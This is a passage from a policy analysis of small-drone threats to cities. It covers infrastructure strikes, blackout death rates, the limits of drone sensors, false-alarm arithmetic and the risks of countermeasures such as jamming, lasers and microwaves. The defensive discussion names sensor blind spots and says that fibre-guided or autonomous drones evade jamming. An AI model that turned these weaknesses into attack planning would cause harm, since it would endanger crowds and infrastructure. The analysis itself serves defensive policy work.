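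For now, practical experience may matter more than advice from a chatbot. People who have flown drones in a war know how the equipment behaves in bad conditions, which is difficult to learn from written instructions. Kempkey and colleagues find that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

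## Could drone attacks on infrastructure cause many deaths?

Drone attacks on oil plants, power stations and airports have done enormous damage but caused few confirmed deaths. States carried out most of the serious attacks, using aircraft much larger than a small drone. A long power outage across a big city could kill dozens of people, but a few small drones would probably not cause such an outage.

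Attacks on infrastructure can kill people in three ways. The explosion can kill workers or passengers at the site. Fire or toxic gas can spread and kill people nearby. The loss of a service such as electricity or water can kill people far away, because their homes are freezing or their medical equipment has stopped.

### Strikes on oil, power and water plants

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit oil sites at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials counted 18 drones and seven missiles. The drones were fixed-wing aircraft that flew hundreds of kilometres, far beyond the range of a small multi-rotor. The strike halted about half of the country's oil production, roughly 5 per cent of world supply, but officials reported no deaths. Aramco, the state oil company, restored production within weeks. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack. The United States, Saudi Arabia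 and several European governments blamed Iran, which denied it.

Iran's strikes on its neighbours in 2026 give a much longer record. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran retaliated against refineries, power stations, airports and desalination plants, which turn seawater into drinking water. It hit some Kuwaiti sites repeatedly, according to ACLED, a project that records political violence. The New Arab's *Mapping the attacks on the Gulf since the US-Iran ceasefire* reports that dozens of drones did "severe material damage" to Kuwaiti oil facilities, power stations and desalination plants just after a ceasefire began, and that one person died in a further drone attack. In July, after the ceasefire had collapsed, strikes injured several people at a Kuwaiti oil facility and started a fire that shut down several generating units, Fortune (2026) reported. Those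 strikes may have involved missiles as well as drones.

Some of the damage came from drones that air defences had shot down. Their debris started several fires at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi, according to Ahram Online's *Drone strikes hit 2 petrochemical plants, desalination facility in Gulf states* (2026).

Iran was firing large, long-range drones such as the Shahed. If months of strikes with these weapons killed few people at industrial sites, small drones would probably kill fewer. But Kuwait is an imperfect guide to what would happen in a city at peace, because it had air defences and expected attacks. Its authorities also declined to say where the July strikes landed, so outsiders could not easily check the damage.

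Leiden University's *How realistic is a drone attack in the Netherlands?* (2026) reports that Stijn Willem van 't Land found 34 attacks or attempted attacks involving drones in the West between 2010 and 2025. The main targets seem to have been individuals rather than infrastructure, partly because commercial drones can carry only a small explosive charge.

Fires and toxic releases can be much deadlier than the Gulf strikes were. A gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion in the port of Beirut killed more than 200 in 2020. Both were accidents that followed years of neglect. No drone attack has caused a release on that scale, and most industrial fires never reach people living nearby.

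The number of deaths also depends on how many people are at the site. In October 2025, Russian drones hit two trains at Shostka station in northern Ukraine, killing one person and injuring about 30, according to Ukrainian officials. The attack meets this report's definition of a mass-casualty attack, but the drones were again the larger, long-range kind.

### A failed attack and a disputed warning in Europe

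On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives came down at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, near a Ukrainian cargo plane that had been carrying munitions to Ukraine. It failed to explode, and a police bomb squad defused it. *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives* (Höller, 2026) reports that German media later described two similar drones at or near the airport, but it does not give the size of any of the drones.

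Germany blamed Russia, citing police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence. A US defence official told CNN that the drone belonged to a Russian intelligence service and carried military-grade explosives, according to KRDO, an American broadcaster. President Vladimir Putin accused Germany of falsifying evidence. If Germany is right, even a state intelligence service with military explosives failed to detonate this drone.

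In September, the Spanish newspaper El Mundo reported that the CIA had warned several European governments of a possible Russian drone attack on Spain, France or Italy. An anonymous source close to Lithuania's defence ministry said that Russia might launch the drones from a container on a ship, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CIA warned Italy, Spain and France of possible Russian drone attacks* (2026). The Insider's *U.S. intelligence warns Spain, France and Italy* (2026) also relies on El Mundo, so it does not independently confirm the story.

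Larger news organisations support the broader claim that Washington was worried, but only El Mundo has reported the alleged plan to attack Spain, France or Italy. CIA director John Ratcliffe travelled to Moscow on 25 August. The Wall Street Journal and Politico both reported, from unnamed sources, that he had warned Russia against attacking NATO countries, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Politico's sources mentioned Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in particular. *Poland and the Baltics risk Russian sabotage for backing Ukraine, Bloomberg says* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes an earlier Bloomberg report of a CIA alert about sabotage in Poland and the Baltic states.

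El Mundo identified the drone as the Gerbera, which weighs up to 18 kilograms and has a reported range of up to 600 kilometres. It is light enough to count as small under most American rules, but it needs a catapult to take off. El Mundo's journalists thought one Gerbera could start a fire or paralyse a port or airport for a while, but could not destroy a large facility. They suggested the main aim might be economic and political damage.

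### Closing an airport without a weapon

Airports often close because of unarmed drones, and sometimes because of sightings that may be mistaken. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for four hours after people reported drones nearby. The closure affected about 20,000 passengers, according to Chatham House's *A ‘Drone Wall’ is needed for Europe to defend* (2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incidents that month the most serious hybrid attacks (hostile acts short of open war) yet on Danish infrastructure.

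Danish police investigated for nine months and closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at Copenhagen Airport, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*. Eight of Denmark's twelve police districts had reached conclusions by June 2026, and none of the eight could establish that anyone had flown a drone illegally, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). The armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that drones had flown over military installations several times, but they did not say who was responsible.

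Copenhagen was part of a wave of reports. INTERPOL's *Innovation* says that eleven European countries reported more than sixty sightings of unauthorised drones over airports and military sites between September and November 2025. The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about sixty sightings in eleven countries from August onwards and found confirmed Russian drones in only four cases, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Those four were in Poland, Romania and Moldova, where NATO aircraft shot the drones down or investigators identified the wreckage. Trouw could not verify about 40 of the others and found a different explanation for at least 14. Some witnesses had seen aeroplanes, helicopters, stars or planets.

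In *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, Edwards, O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) argue that Trouw's results do not clear Russia. They think the Kremlin highly likely ran a drone campaign over Europe, and that ships linked to Russia likely launched some of the aircraft. European radar tracks small, low-flying aircraft poorly, so most sightings would go unconfirmed even if the drones were real. Many of the incidents they consider most important happened at night near sensitive sites, where hobbyists rarely fly.

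That is a reasonable warning against treating "unconfirmed" as "false". But Edwards and colleagues also suggest that many false reports fit a Russian plan to create confusion. If both real drones and false alarms support the theory, we can't test it by counting sightings. Critics quoted by The Insider add that the evidence about ships is mainly that they were in the area, sometimes more than 100 kilometres away.

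None of these accounts attributes a death to an airport closure. Closures mostly cause delay and expense, and a drone can force one without carrying explosives.

### How a power cut kills

Losing electricity is more dangerous. Since October 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and grid with missiles and long-range drones, mostly of the Shahed type. In June 2026, it launched 5,920 drones and missiles at civilian targets of all kinds, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The foundation says Ukraine stopped about 90 per cent of the drones. If nearly all of the 5,920 were drones, about 600 got through that month.

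Attacks on this scale have left Ukrainians without electricity for many hours a day in winter, but they have not permanently shut down the grid. There is no agreed count of deaths from the power cuts. These deaths are very hard to distinguish because the war kills people in so many other ways and has driven so many from their homes.

Texas provides a clearer count. In February 2021, a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas supplies just as people were turning up their heating. To save the grid from total collapse, its operator ordered cuts that left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, some for as long as four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths linked to the storm:

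- 161 people died from exposure to cold.
- 25 died when an existing illness became worse.
- 22 died in road accidents.
- 19 died from carbon monoxide, which builds up when people run generators or burn fuel indoors.
- 19 died in fires or falls.

Some of them would have died even if the power had stayed on, since ice caused many of the road accidents. The official count also missed people. BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people died than is normal for the season.

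The next table compares Texas with three other blackouts. The death counts come from different methods, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Blackout | People affected, roughly | Longest cuts | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas, February 2021** | 10 million | Four days, in severe cold | 246, official count | 25 |
| **New York City, August 2003** | 8 million | About a day, in summer heat | 90, statistical estimate by Anderson and Bell | 11 |
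| **Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022** | 100,000 | Four days, in cool weather | 1 | 10 |
| **Spain and Portugal, April 2025** | 55 million | Less than a day, in mild weather | Fewer than 12, press reports | 0.2 or less |

At the official Texas rate, a power cut would have to affect about a million people to kill two dozen of them, and at the rates in New York and Moore County, more than two million. If BuzzFeed's estimate for Texas is more accurate, about 350,000 people without power for days in severe cold would be enough.

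Losing water could be even worse. Desalination provides about 90 per cent of Kuwait's water, and a small country such as Bahrain could use up its reserves within days if its plants stopped, according to To Vima. An Iranian drone damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain in March, but officials said supplies continued as normal, according to The New Arab's *US, Israel strike Iranian fuel depots as IRGC targets Gulf desalination plant*.

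### Could small drones cause an outage that long?

A few people can black out a small area for days. In Moore County, someone shot at two electricity substations, and one woman died after her oxygen machine lost power. Skyler Philippi planned to attack a Nashville substation with a drone. Small drones can also destroy expensive equipment, as Ukraine showed when it struck parked bombers in Russia. An outage as long as the one in Texas is therefore possible, but it would probably affect far fewer people.

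Grid operators try to run their networks so that any one major part can fail without anyone losing power. But sometimes several parts fail together and the failures spread. In August 2003, faults that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, including in New York. Most of the equipment was undamaged, so operators restored most of the supply within a day or two. Wrecked equipment takes longer to replace, but its loss usually cuts power to a smaller area.

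The Texas blackout was so deadly because it was widespread and long, and it was caused by a storm that disabled hundreds of generating units. To cause a similar blackout, attackers would have to damage equipment in many places faster than engineers could repair it. Russia has struggled to do this in Ukraine, even with thousands of much larger aircraft a month.

With bad luck, a small attack might still set off a widespread but brief power failure. The estimate for New York suggests that even a one-day blackout could kill dozens of people. Such failures are rare, however, and an attacker could not count on causing one.

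### Spare equipment and repair

A utility that can replace damaged parts quickly can limit the harm from an outage, whether a drone, a storm or an accident caused it. Repair also doesn't depend on recognising a hostile drone in time or stopping it, and most operators have no legal authority to stop one. Aramco's recovery in 2019 and Ukraine's years of repairs, with equipment donated by its allies, show how much repair can achieve.

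The main objection to keeping spare equipment is its cost. Manufacturers can take more than a year to deliver some heavy equipment, so utilities need to buy spares long before an emergency. A spare may then sit unused for decades, and a part that suits one site may not fit another. Utilities can reduce the expense by sharing spares and using standard designs where possible.

Repairs also do little to help people in the first hours of a power cut. Hospitals need generators with enough fuel, and patients who depend on machines at home need batteries or somewhere with power to go. In cold weather, cities can open heated buildings and check on older people who live alone. Battery-powered alarms might have saved some of the 19 Texans who died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

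## Why is a hostile drone hard to recognise over a city?

Police with good equipment can detect most drones over a stadium, but no sensor can detect the pilot's intent. People fly drones illegally over cities thousands of times a month, and nearly all of these flights are harmless. A system for identifying the rare attacker will therefore raise many false alarms unless its error rate is very low.

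### What each sensor measures

Defenders mainly use five kinds of sensor. The table shows what each can establish in good conditions.

| Sensor | Is it a drone? | Where is the drone? | Where is the pilot? | Is it carrying anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote ID receiver** | Yes, and which one | Yes | Usually | No |
| **Radio detector** | Often, and sometimes the model | Roughly, with several detectors | Sometimes | No |
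| **Radar** | Sometimes | Yes, and how fast it is moving | No | No |
| **Camera** | Yes, if it is close enough | Its direction | Only if in view | Sometimes |
| **Microphone** | Often, at short range | Its rough direction | No | Not reliably |

Remote ID is a signal in which a drone broadcasts its identity, position and speed, and usually the position of its controller. The controller's position would be especially useful to police, because finding the pilot is one of their biggest difficulties, according to GAO's *As Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety* (2024). But the local forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and some may not have the equipment to read it. Many drones also don't broadcast it. AUVSI, a drone industry association, put compliance below 50 per cent, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection,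 Mitigation in US Airspace*. An attacker has no reason to broadcast, but so many hobbyists don't either that a drone without a Remote ID signal is not especially suspicious.

A radio detector picks up signals between a drone and its controller and compares them with a library of known types. Several detectors together can estimate where a signal is coming from. In a city, they have to distinguish that signal from those of thousands of Wi-Fi routers, phones and other devices, many of them on the same frequencies. Walls also reflect radio waves, so a signal may seem to come from the wrong street. Drones guided by optical fibre or onboard software may emit little or no radio signal.

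Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so it works even if the drone transmits nothing. The delay before an echo returns gives the drone's distance, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. But a small plastic drone can return an echo about as strong as a bird's. Some radars look for the flicker that spinning propellers add to the echo, but this is faint at long range. Buildings block the radio waves and produce echoes of their own. Police1's *The next drone threat won’t look like the last*, a trade column, warns that both radar and cameras work badly among buildings and trees.

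A camera can show whether the radar has found a drone or a gull. At close range, it may also show whether the drone is carrying something. But a camera that can see this much detail covers only a small part of the sky, so another sensor usually has to point it in the right direction. Cathy Lanier, head of security at the National Football League, describes such a system in *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), from the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank on American policing. When the league's equipment detects a drone, a stadium camera automatically turns towards it. Darkness, fog and glare make the picture worse, although a thermal camera can help at night.

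Microphones pick up the whine of motors and propellers, and software compares it with recordings of known drones. This method works without a radio signal or a clear view. But the sound fades within a few hundred metres, and traffic or a cheering crowd can drown it out even at much shorter distances.

These sensors fail in different ways, so several together work better than any one alone. The Center for Internet Security's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2026) recommends starting with Remote ID and radio monitoring, which are relatively cheap, and adding radar and cameras where the risk is high. It still lists high false-detection rates in dense cities as a limitation. Equipment from different agencies can also interfere, and CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* notes that two agencies' sensors may blind each other. A standard test would help buyers compare products. The EU-funded COURAGEOUS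 project is trying to develop one, according to Unmanned Airspace's *CTPN report calls on public authorities to prepare*.

In 2026, a drone hovered over the field during a sold-out concert at the University of Tennessee, and the stadium's detection software did not pick it up. The university's police chief, Sean Patterson, told PERF about the incident, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), a blog post about PERF's September 2026 report.

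### Why intent is harder to judge

A drone that is about to attack a crowd can look just like one that is about to film it. Both fly towards the crowd, and both pilots may be breaking the law. A load under the drone doesn't prove that it is hostile, because drones also carry parcels, lights and film equipment. Participants at PERF's meeting heard that Michigan State University uses drones to spray its crops.

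Some of the drones over a city belong to the police. New York's police department flew its own drones 2,595 times between January and March 2026, or about 29 times a day, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NYPD Stands Up Permanent Counter-Drone Unit Under Safer Skies Act*. Federal agencies do not always know which flights other agencies are making or have approved. People reported many mysterious drones over American cities and bases in late 2024 and early 2025. Some were on research flights that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised, according to the US Army War College's podcast War Room (2026). A shared, up-to-date list of authorised flights would let police rule out many drones at once, but it would not show which of the others were hostile.

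The best way to establish intent is usually to find the pilot. Security officials say they can resolve virtually all illegal flights by finding the pilot and giving them a talking-to, according to *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU campaigns against broad police powers, but this claim comes from the officials. Lanier also gives much of the credit for the NFL's security to the officers who look for pilots during games.

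Talking to the pilot takes time, however. Officials defending the 2026 World Cup estimated that they had about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone, according to CSIS. Officers might reach a pilot in the car park that quickly, but probably not one on a roof several streets away. They may have to decide how to treat the drone before they know anything about the pilot. For this reason, McNabb (2026), in *After 700 Drone Seizures, What Did the FIFA World Cup Really Prove?*, thinks the authorities were right to treat every unauthorised drone as a potential threat. The FBI had said before the tournament that it would do so, according to ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026).

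### How many illegal flights are there?

PERF's September report, *A Clear and Present Danger*, draws on a survey of 269 police agencies and on the meeting in May. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, helps to fund the series in which the report appears. The report's three best-known figures, from New York, the NFL and the World Cup, show that illegal flying is very common, but they do not show how many of those flights were threats.

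New York had about 23,000 illicit drone flights a month in June and July 2025, according to Jason Huerta, a deputy chief in the city's police department. That is about one every two minutes. SmarterArticles notes that the city bans almost all take-offs and landings without a permit, so even someone filming their own garden from the air is probably breaking the law. Multiplying the monthly figure by twelve would probably overstate the yearly total, because more people are likely to fly in summer, but the figure also leaves out any flights the police missed.

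The NFL recorded about 2,800 violations of the restricted airspace around its stadiums in the 2025 season, or roughly ten per regular-season game. That is close to the 2,845 incidents CSIS reports for 2023, but far more than the dozen or so it reports for 2017. Much of the increase since 2017 may reflect better detection, because every NFL stadium has been required to have detection equipment since 2021.

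American agencies seized more than 700 drones near World Cup venues and fan zones in 11 cities, according to Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). PERF found no reports that any of them were armed. The agencies had detected about 1,600 drones, according to Putman's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). Officers could closely examine only the drones they seized, so PERF's finding covers fewer than half of those detected. There is no sign that the others were dangerous, since none of them attacked anyone.

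Micheal Torphy, an FBI official who works on drones, told PERF that about 99.5 per cent of the operators the bureau encounters are "careless and clueless". He called Remote ID "a 99 percent solution", arguing that it is useful even though it catches only such people. That figure is optimistic if AUVSI is right that fewer than half of drones comply. It also measures success by the number of pilots found, whereas counter-terrorism aims to find the very few who are dangerous.

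In New York, the other 0.5 per cent would amount to 115 flights a month by people who know they are breaking the rules. Not all of them would be planning to kill, as some might be smuggling, spying on a neighbour or ignoring a law they dislike. Torphy's figure also seems to be a rough estimate from experience. The FBI meets only the pilots it can find, and someone planning an attack would presumably try harder not to be found.

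### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that one of New York's 23,000 monthly flights is hostile, and that a detection system is certain to catch it but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless flights. One per cent of 22,999 is about 230, so the police get about 231 alarms, only one of which is real. The chance that any given alarm is the attacker is therefore about 0.4 per cent.

When the base rate, meaning the share of flights that are hostile, is tiny, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The next table shows how accurate the system would have to be. Its error rates are invented, and it still assumes that the system never misses the hostile flight.

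| Harmless flights wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2,300 | 0.04% |
| **1%** | 230 | 0.4% |
| **0.1%** | 23 | 4% |
| **0.01%** | 2 | 30% |

One hostile flight a month is also a very pessimistic assumption for a city with no known drone attack. With one hostile flight a year and 23,000 flights a month, a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 2,760 false alarms for each real threat. Birds misidentified as drones would add to that total.

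Simple rules for spotting suspicious drones would flag many harmless ones. If the police treated every drone without Remote ID as a threat, and half of illicit flights lacked it, they would get about 11,500 false alarms a month.

Requiring two separate checks to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless flights and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01 per cent, or about two flights a month. But the system will also miss more attackers, because two checks that each catch 90 per cent of hostile drones will both catch only 81 per cent. The checks' mistakes are also often related, which makes shared false alarms more common. A harmless drone that flies low over a crowd with a parcel could look suspicious on both radar and camera.

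Police can also reduce false alarms by watching fewer places. At a 1 per cent error rate, a full NFL season would produce about 28 false alarms across the whole league, far fewer than New York would have in a month. But this leaves the rest of the city less protected, including open-air gatherings that lack the equipment of a major stadium.

A group of drones would be easier to recognise as a threat than a single drone. Two or three drones over a stadium may well be a coincidence, because hobbyists often turn up at the same event. Ten that approach together from the same direction are much less likely to be a coincidence, unless a light show is planned. The police would have better grounds to act quickly, but they would have more drones to deal with in the same 90 seconds.

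### When should a crowd be moved?

The police cannot evacuate a crowd every time a system flags a drone. At 230 false alarms a month, New York would evacuate crowds seven or eight times a day, and each evacuation would risk a crush like the one on the Baghdad bridge.

There may not be time to evacuate. Patterson told PERF that his stadium was more than 100 years old and that he could not get 80,000 people out. Sending people outside could also leave them more exposed than they were in their seats. It may be safer to pause the event, move those nearest the drone under cover, and give everyone else calm instructions.

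The NFL's policy is to stop play and clear the field when someone spots a drone, according to Unmanned Airspace. This protects the players, who can leave quickly, and gives security staff time to investigate while the spectators stay where they are. The league cannot be doing this for every violation it counts, or it would stop the average game about ten times. Most of those drones are presumably near the stadium, not above the field.

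A cautious response can be disruptive even when nobody gets hurt. In July 2022, one unauthorised drone near Reagan National Airport in Washington halted flights for 45 minutes, delaying more than 140 and cancelling ten, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A city that reacted this strongly to every alarm would itself cause much of the disruption an attacker might seek. But staff who have dealt with hundreds of harmless drones may be slow to react to a dangerous one. Organisers can reduce both problems by deciding in advance what evidence justifies each response, from a closer look to a pause to moving the crowd.

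### What false alarms cost lawful pilots

FPRI's *Managing the Unmanned Threat to the Homeland* (2025) counts more than one million lawfully registered drones in the United States and describes police receiving a great many drone reports, often about hobbyists who have strayed into restricted airspace. Police will stop more harmless pilots if they take each report more seriously. Stanley describes multiple cases in which police who disliked someone flying a drone falsely accused that person of endangering officers or others with it. Journalists and protesters have particular reason to worry about such accusations because they often fly drones near the police.

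Large no-fly zones make the police's work easier because fewer drones have a reason to be inside them, but they also stop people who would otherwise fly legally. A reader in the Dallas area commented under McNabb's article that the World Cup zones covered places that never held a match or a practice, that pilots had nobody to ask for an exemption, and that even public safety teams had trouble with the zones. Another reader thought pilots should simply not fly there.

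McNabb suggests putting warnings in ticket confirmations, hotel check-ins and flight-planning apps to reduce accidental violations. Attackers would ignore them, but the police would have fewer harmless drones to investigate. If half of New York's illicit flights stopped, the system in the example, with the same sensors, would raise 115 false alarms a month instead of 230.

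## Why is it hard to stop drones above a crowd without hurting people?

Police can stop a drone by disrupting its signals, catching it, shooting it or damaging it with a beam of energy. But most of these methods make the drone fall, and some also disrupt phones or endanger aircraft. Police may have less than a minute to choose a method, and most methods can stop only one drone at a time.

### How long do defenders have?

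Suppose a sensor detects a drone 1,000 metres from a crowd, flying towards it at 20 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 50 seconds. If the police take 30 seconds to identify it and decide what to do, they have 20 seconds left, enough for four five-second attempts to stop it. If each attempt has an even chance of working, all four will fail about 6 per cent of the time. If the police take ten seconds longer to decide, they have time for only two attempts, and the risk that both fail is 25 per cent.

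The fourth attempt also comes too late to protect the people below. A drone that loses power 100 metres up takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground, and at 20 metres a second it could travel 90 metres forward in that time. The police have to stop it at least 90 metres from the crowd to make it land short, which leaves time for three attempts.

These numbers are invented but close to real estimates. Townsend-Drake gives the usual speed of a consumer drone as 40 to 70 miles an hour, so it would cover a mile in 50 to 90 seconds. Officials at the World Cup expected to have about 90 seconds to decide. In a city, buildings may hide a drone until it is much closer.

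### Jamming and taking over the controls

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that carry a drone's commands or satellite navigation signals. A consumer drone that loses its pilot's signal usually hovers, lands or returns to where it took off. American troops on the Mexican border have used jamming to send some drones back towards their pilots, as Ryan reports in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (2026).

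Officials told reporters that they had stopped about 300 drones with suspected cartel links between January and early September 2026. C4ISRNET (2026) puts the number of cartel drones crossing the border at 1,000 a month. If both figures are right, the troops stopped about 4 per cent of them. That percentage is a poor measure of how well jamming works, because the border is about 3,100 kilometres long and most of the drones probably never came near a jammer.

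Jamming has no effect on a drone that needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation. Ukraine's national police chief told visiting American officers this, according to PERF's *What America can learn from Ukraine about the danger posed by drones* (2025). Kallenborn and Sullivan note in HSToday that US domestic defences have often relied on jamming, so they expect more autonomous drones to be a problem for the police.

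Jamming can also cut off other people's communications. Many drones use the same frequencies as Wi-Fi, and a powerful jammer could interfere with phones and radios just when people need to call an ambulance. Interference with aircraft could be worse. In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received false warnings that they were about to collide with another aircraft, though nobody was hurt. Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment nearby.

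Taking over the control link is more precise. The equipment detects the drone's control signals and transmits its own commands, so the police can fly the drone away and land it. Nothing falls on the crowd, and investigators get an undamaged drone to examine. But the method works only on models whose signals the equipment can imitate, and Townsend-Drake warns that its cost and local laws may make it difficult to use. The police also need an empty place to land the drone, because it may be carrying a bomb.

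There is little public evidence on how often either method succeeds. INTERPOL tested 17 counter-drone products over three days at Oslo's main airport, but an airport is much more open than a city centre. Townsend-Drake writes that manufacturers often have no evidence for the performance they claim, and advises buyers to test equipment where they intend to use it.

### Nets, interceptor drones and guns

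A net stops a drone by tangling its propellers. Officers can fire a net from the ground, but only over a short distance, so the drone may already be almost overhead. An interceptor drone can carry a net much further and, if strong enough, tow the captured drone away from the crowd. Other interceptors ram their targets, and both aircraft may then fall.

Ukraine uses interceptors against Russia's long-range drones. At a demonstration, PERF's delegation saw one that could match the speed of a Shahed. The demonstration doesn't show how often an interceptor would catch a small drone between buildings. It would also have to take off and reach its target within the 20 seconds in the example.

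Guns are cheap and widely available, but a small moving drone is hard to hit. C4ISRNET reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force has sent computerised rifle sights to the Mexican border. The sights track the target and help the shooter fire at the right moment, so fewer shots miss, but any bullet that does miss could hit someone in the crowd when it comes down.

Bullets fired at drones can kill people when they fall. On New Year's Eve in 2003, people in Puerto Rico fired guns into the air to celebrate, and health officials counted 19 injuries from falling bullets, one of them fatal. Bullets fired at a low angle are more dangerous than those fired straight up, because they keep more of their speed. Shotgun pellets slow down much faster, but they have a much shorter range. Kallenborn and Sullivan write that firing over people's heads and doing nothing during an attack are both risky.

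### How badly can a falling drone hurt someone?

The best-known measurements come from American universities that tested collisions between drones and people for the FAA. In tests published in 2017, they struck a crash-test dummy's head with a DJI Phantom 3, a camera drone weighing about 1.2 kilograms, at roughly 15 metres a second. They estimated the chance of a serious head injury at no more than 0.03 per cent and of a neck injury at 11 to 13 per cent. Blocks of wood and steel of the same weight would almost always have caused a serious head injury. The drone did less harm because its plastic body absorbed much of the energy as it bent and broke.

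These results do not apply to every drone. Impact energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so a drone twice as heavy and twice as fast hits with eight times the energy. The figures also exclude propeller cuts and the effects of any explosive.

Small drones have seriously injured people at public events. At a parade in Seattle in 2015, one weighing less than a kilogram hit a building and fell on a woman, knocking her unconscious. In December 2024, several drones fell during a Christmas light show in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery.

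Whether the police should bring a drone down depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Suppose one in 20 downed drones seriously injures a bystander, and a successful attack would seriously injure 20 people. Bringing a drone down then prevents more injuries than it causes if the chance that it is hostile exceeds 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.25 per cent. In the New York example with a 1 per cent error rate, about 0.4 per cent of alarms were real, which is just above that threshold.

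That calculation assumes that bringing down a hostile drone prevents all the harm it would have done. If it prevents only half, perhaps because the drone explodes as it hits the ground, the threshold doubles to 0.5 per cent, and the police should hold back. A method that injures fewer people would lower the threshold, so defenders have good reason to prefer taking over the drone's controls where they can.

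### Lasers and the closure of El Paso's airspace

A laser weapon holds a concentrated beam on one part of a drone until that part fails. It uses no bullets and does not interfere with radio signals. But rain and moist air weaken the beam, the drone still falls, and any light that misses the target continues into the sky. This last danger appears to be why an American airport closed in February 2026.

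Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people, for a planned ten days, but lifted the order the next morning, after more than seven hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights, and some medical evacuation flights had to change their routes, according to Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026), *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace*.

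The Trump administration said that the FAA and the Pentagon had been stopping an incursion by cartel drones. But two anonymous sources told Kim and colleagues that the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a military laser, and one said that CBP had fired it near Fort Bliss, an army base, without coordinating with the FAA. The FAA then closed the airspace to protect airliners. According to DW, the FAA and the Pentagon had already arranged to discuss the laser on 20 February.

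The target may not have been a drone, as a source told ABC News it was a balloon. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, The New York Times later saw internal emails in which an FAA lawyer repeatedly warned that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped.

The link between the laser and the closure is well supported but not officially confirmed. Several news organisations reported it, and Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from neighbouring New Mexico, also said the laser was the cause. But in June he was still asking for an official report on the closure, as Lopez (2026) describes in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*.

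Two weeks after the closure, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone they thought was a threat. The drone belonged to CBP, and the FAA closed more airspace, according to *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). The laser worked in both incidents, but its operators apparently misidentified their targets.

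In March, the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at a missile range in New Mexico. C4ISRNET reports that testers fired it at the body of a grounded Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds, from the weapon's maximum effective range, and found no structural damage. An automatic cut-off also prevents the laser from firing if, for example, it is pointing at a protected zone. In April, the FAA (2026) announced that the system did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". Officials would not give DefenseScoop (2026) a copy of the resulting safety agreement.

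The test is reassuring about distant airliners, but less informative about the danger to pilots' eyes or to aircraft much closer to the laser, where the beam is more concentrated. The FAA's conclusion also concerns passengers in the air, not people under a falling drone.

Since then, the army has used the laser in the Rio Grande Valley, where it destroyed 11 drones in the ten days from 25 August. Ryan reports that suspected drone activity there fell by about 75 per cent, although officials accept that pilots may have changed their routes. The laser can therefore work outside a test range, but stopping several drones at once over a stadium is much harder than destroying about one a day along a border.

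### High-power microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon disables a drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy. The beam is wide enough to hit several drones at once, so armies see it as a promising defence against swarms. In a British trial in Wales, announced in April 2025, soldiers used a lorry-mounted prototype to bring down two groups of eight drones in a single engagement. The prototype stopped more than 100 drones across the trials, at ranges of up to a kilometre. That August, the American company Epirus said its own weapon had disabled 49 drones with one pulse.

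Both tests took place on closed military sites with no bystanders. In a city, the microwave burst could damage civilian electronics, and buildings could reflect it in unexpected directions. If the drones were already above a crowd, every drone in the beam would fall on it at about the same time. Microwaves would be much safer if the police could use them while the drones were still over water or empty ground.

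### How an attack saturates a defence

Suppose ten drones approach and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, one gets through. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 65 per cent.

| Drones launched | Average number that get through, if the defence stops 90% | Chance that at least one gets through, if it stops 90% | Chance that at least one gets through, if it stops 99% |
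|---|---|---|---|
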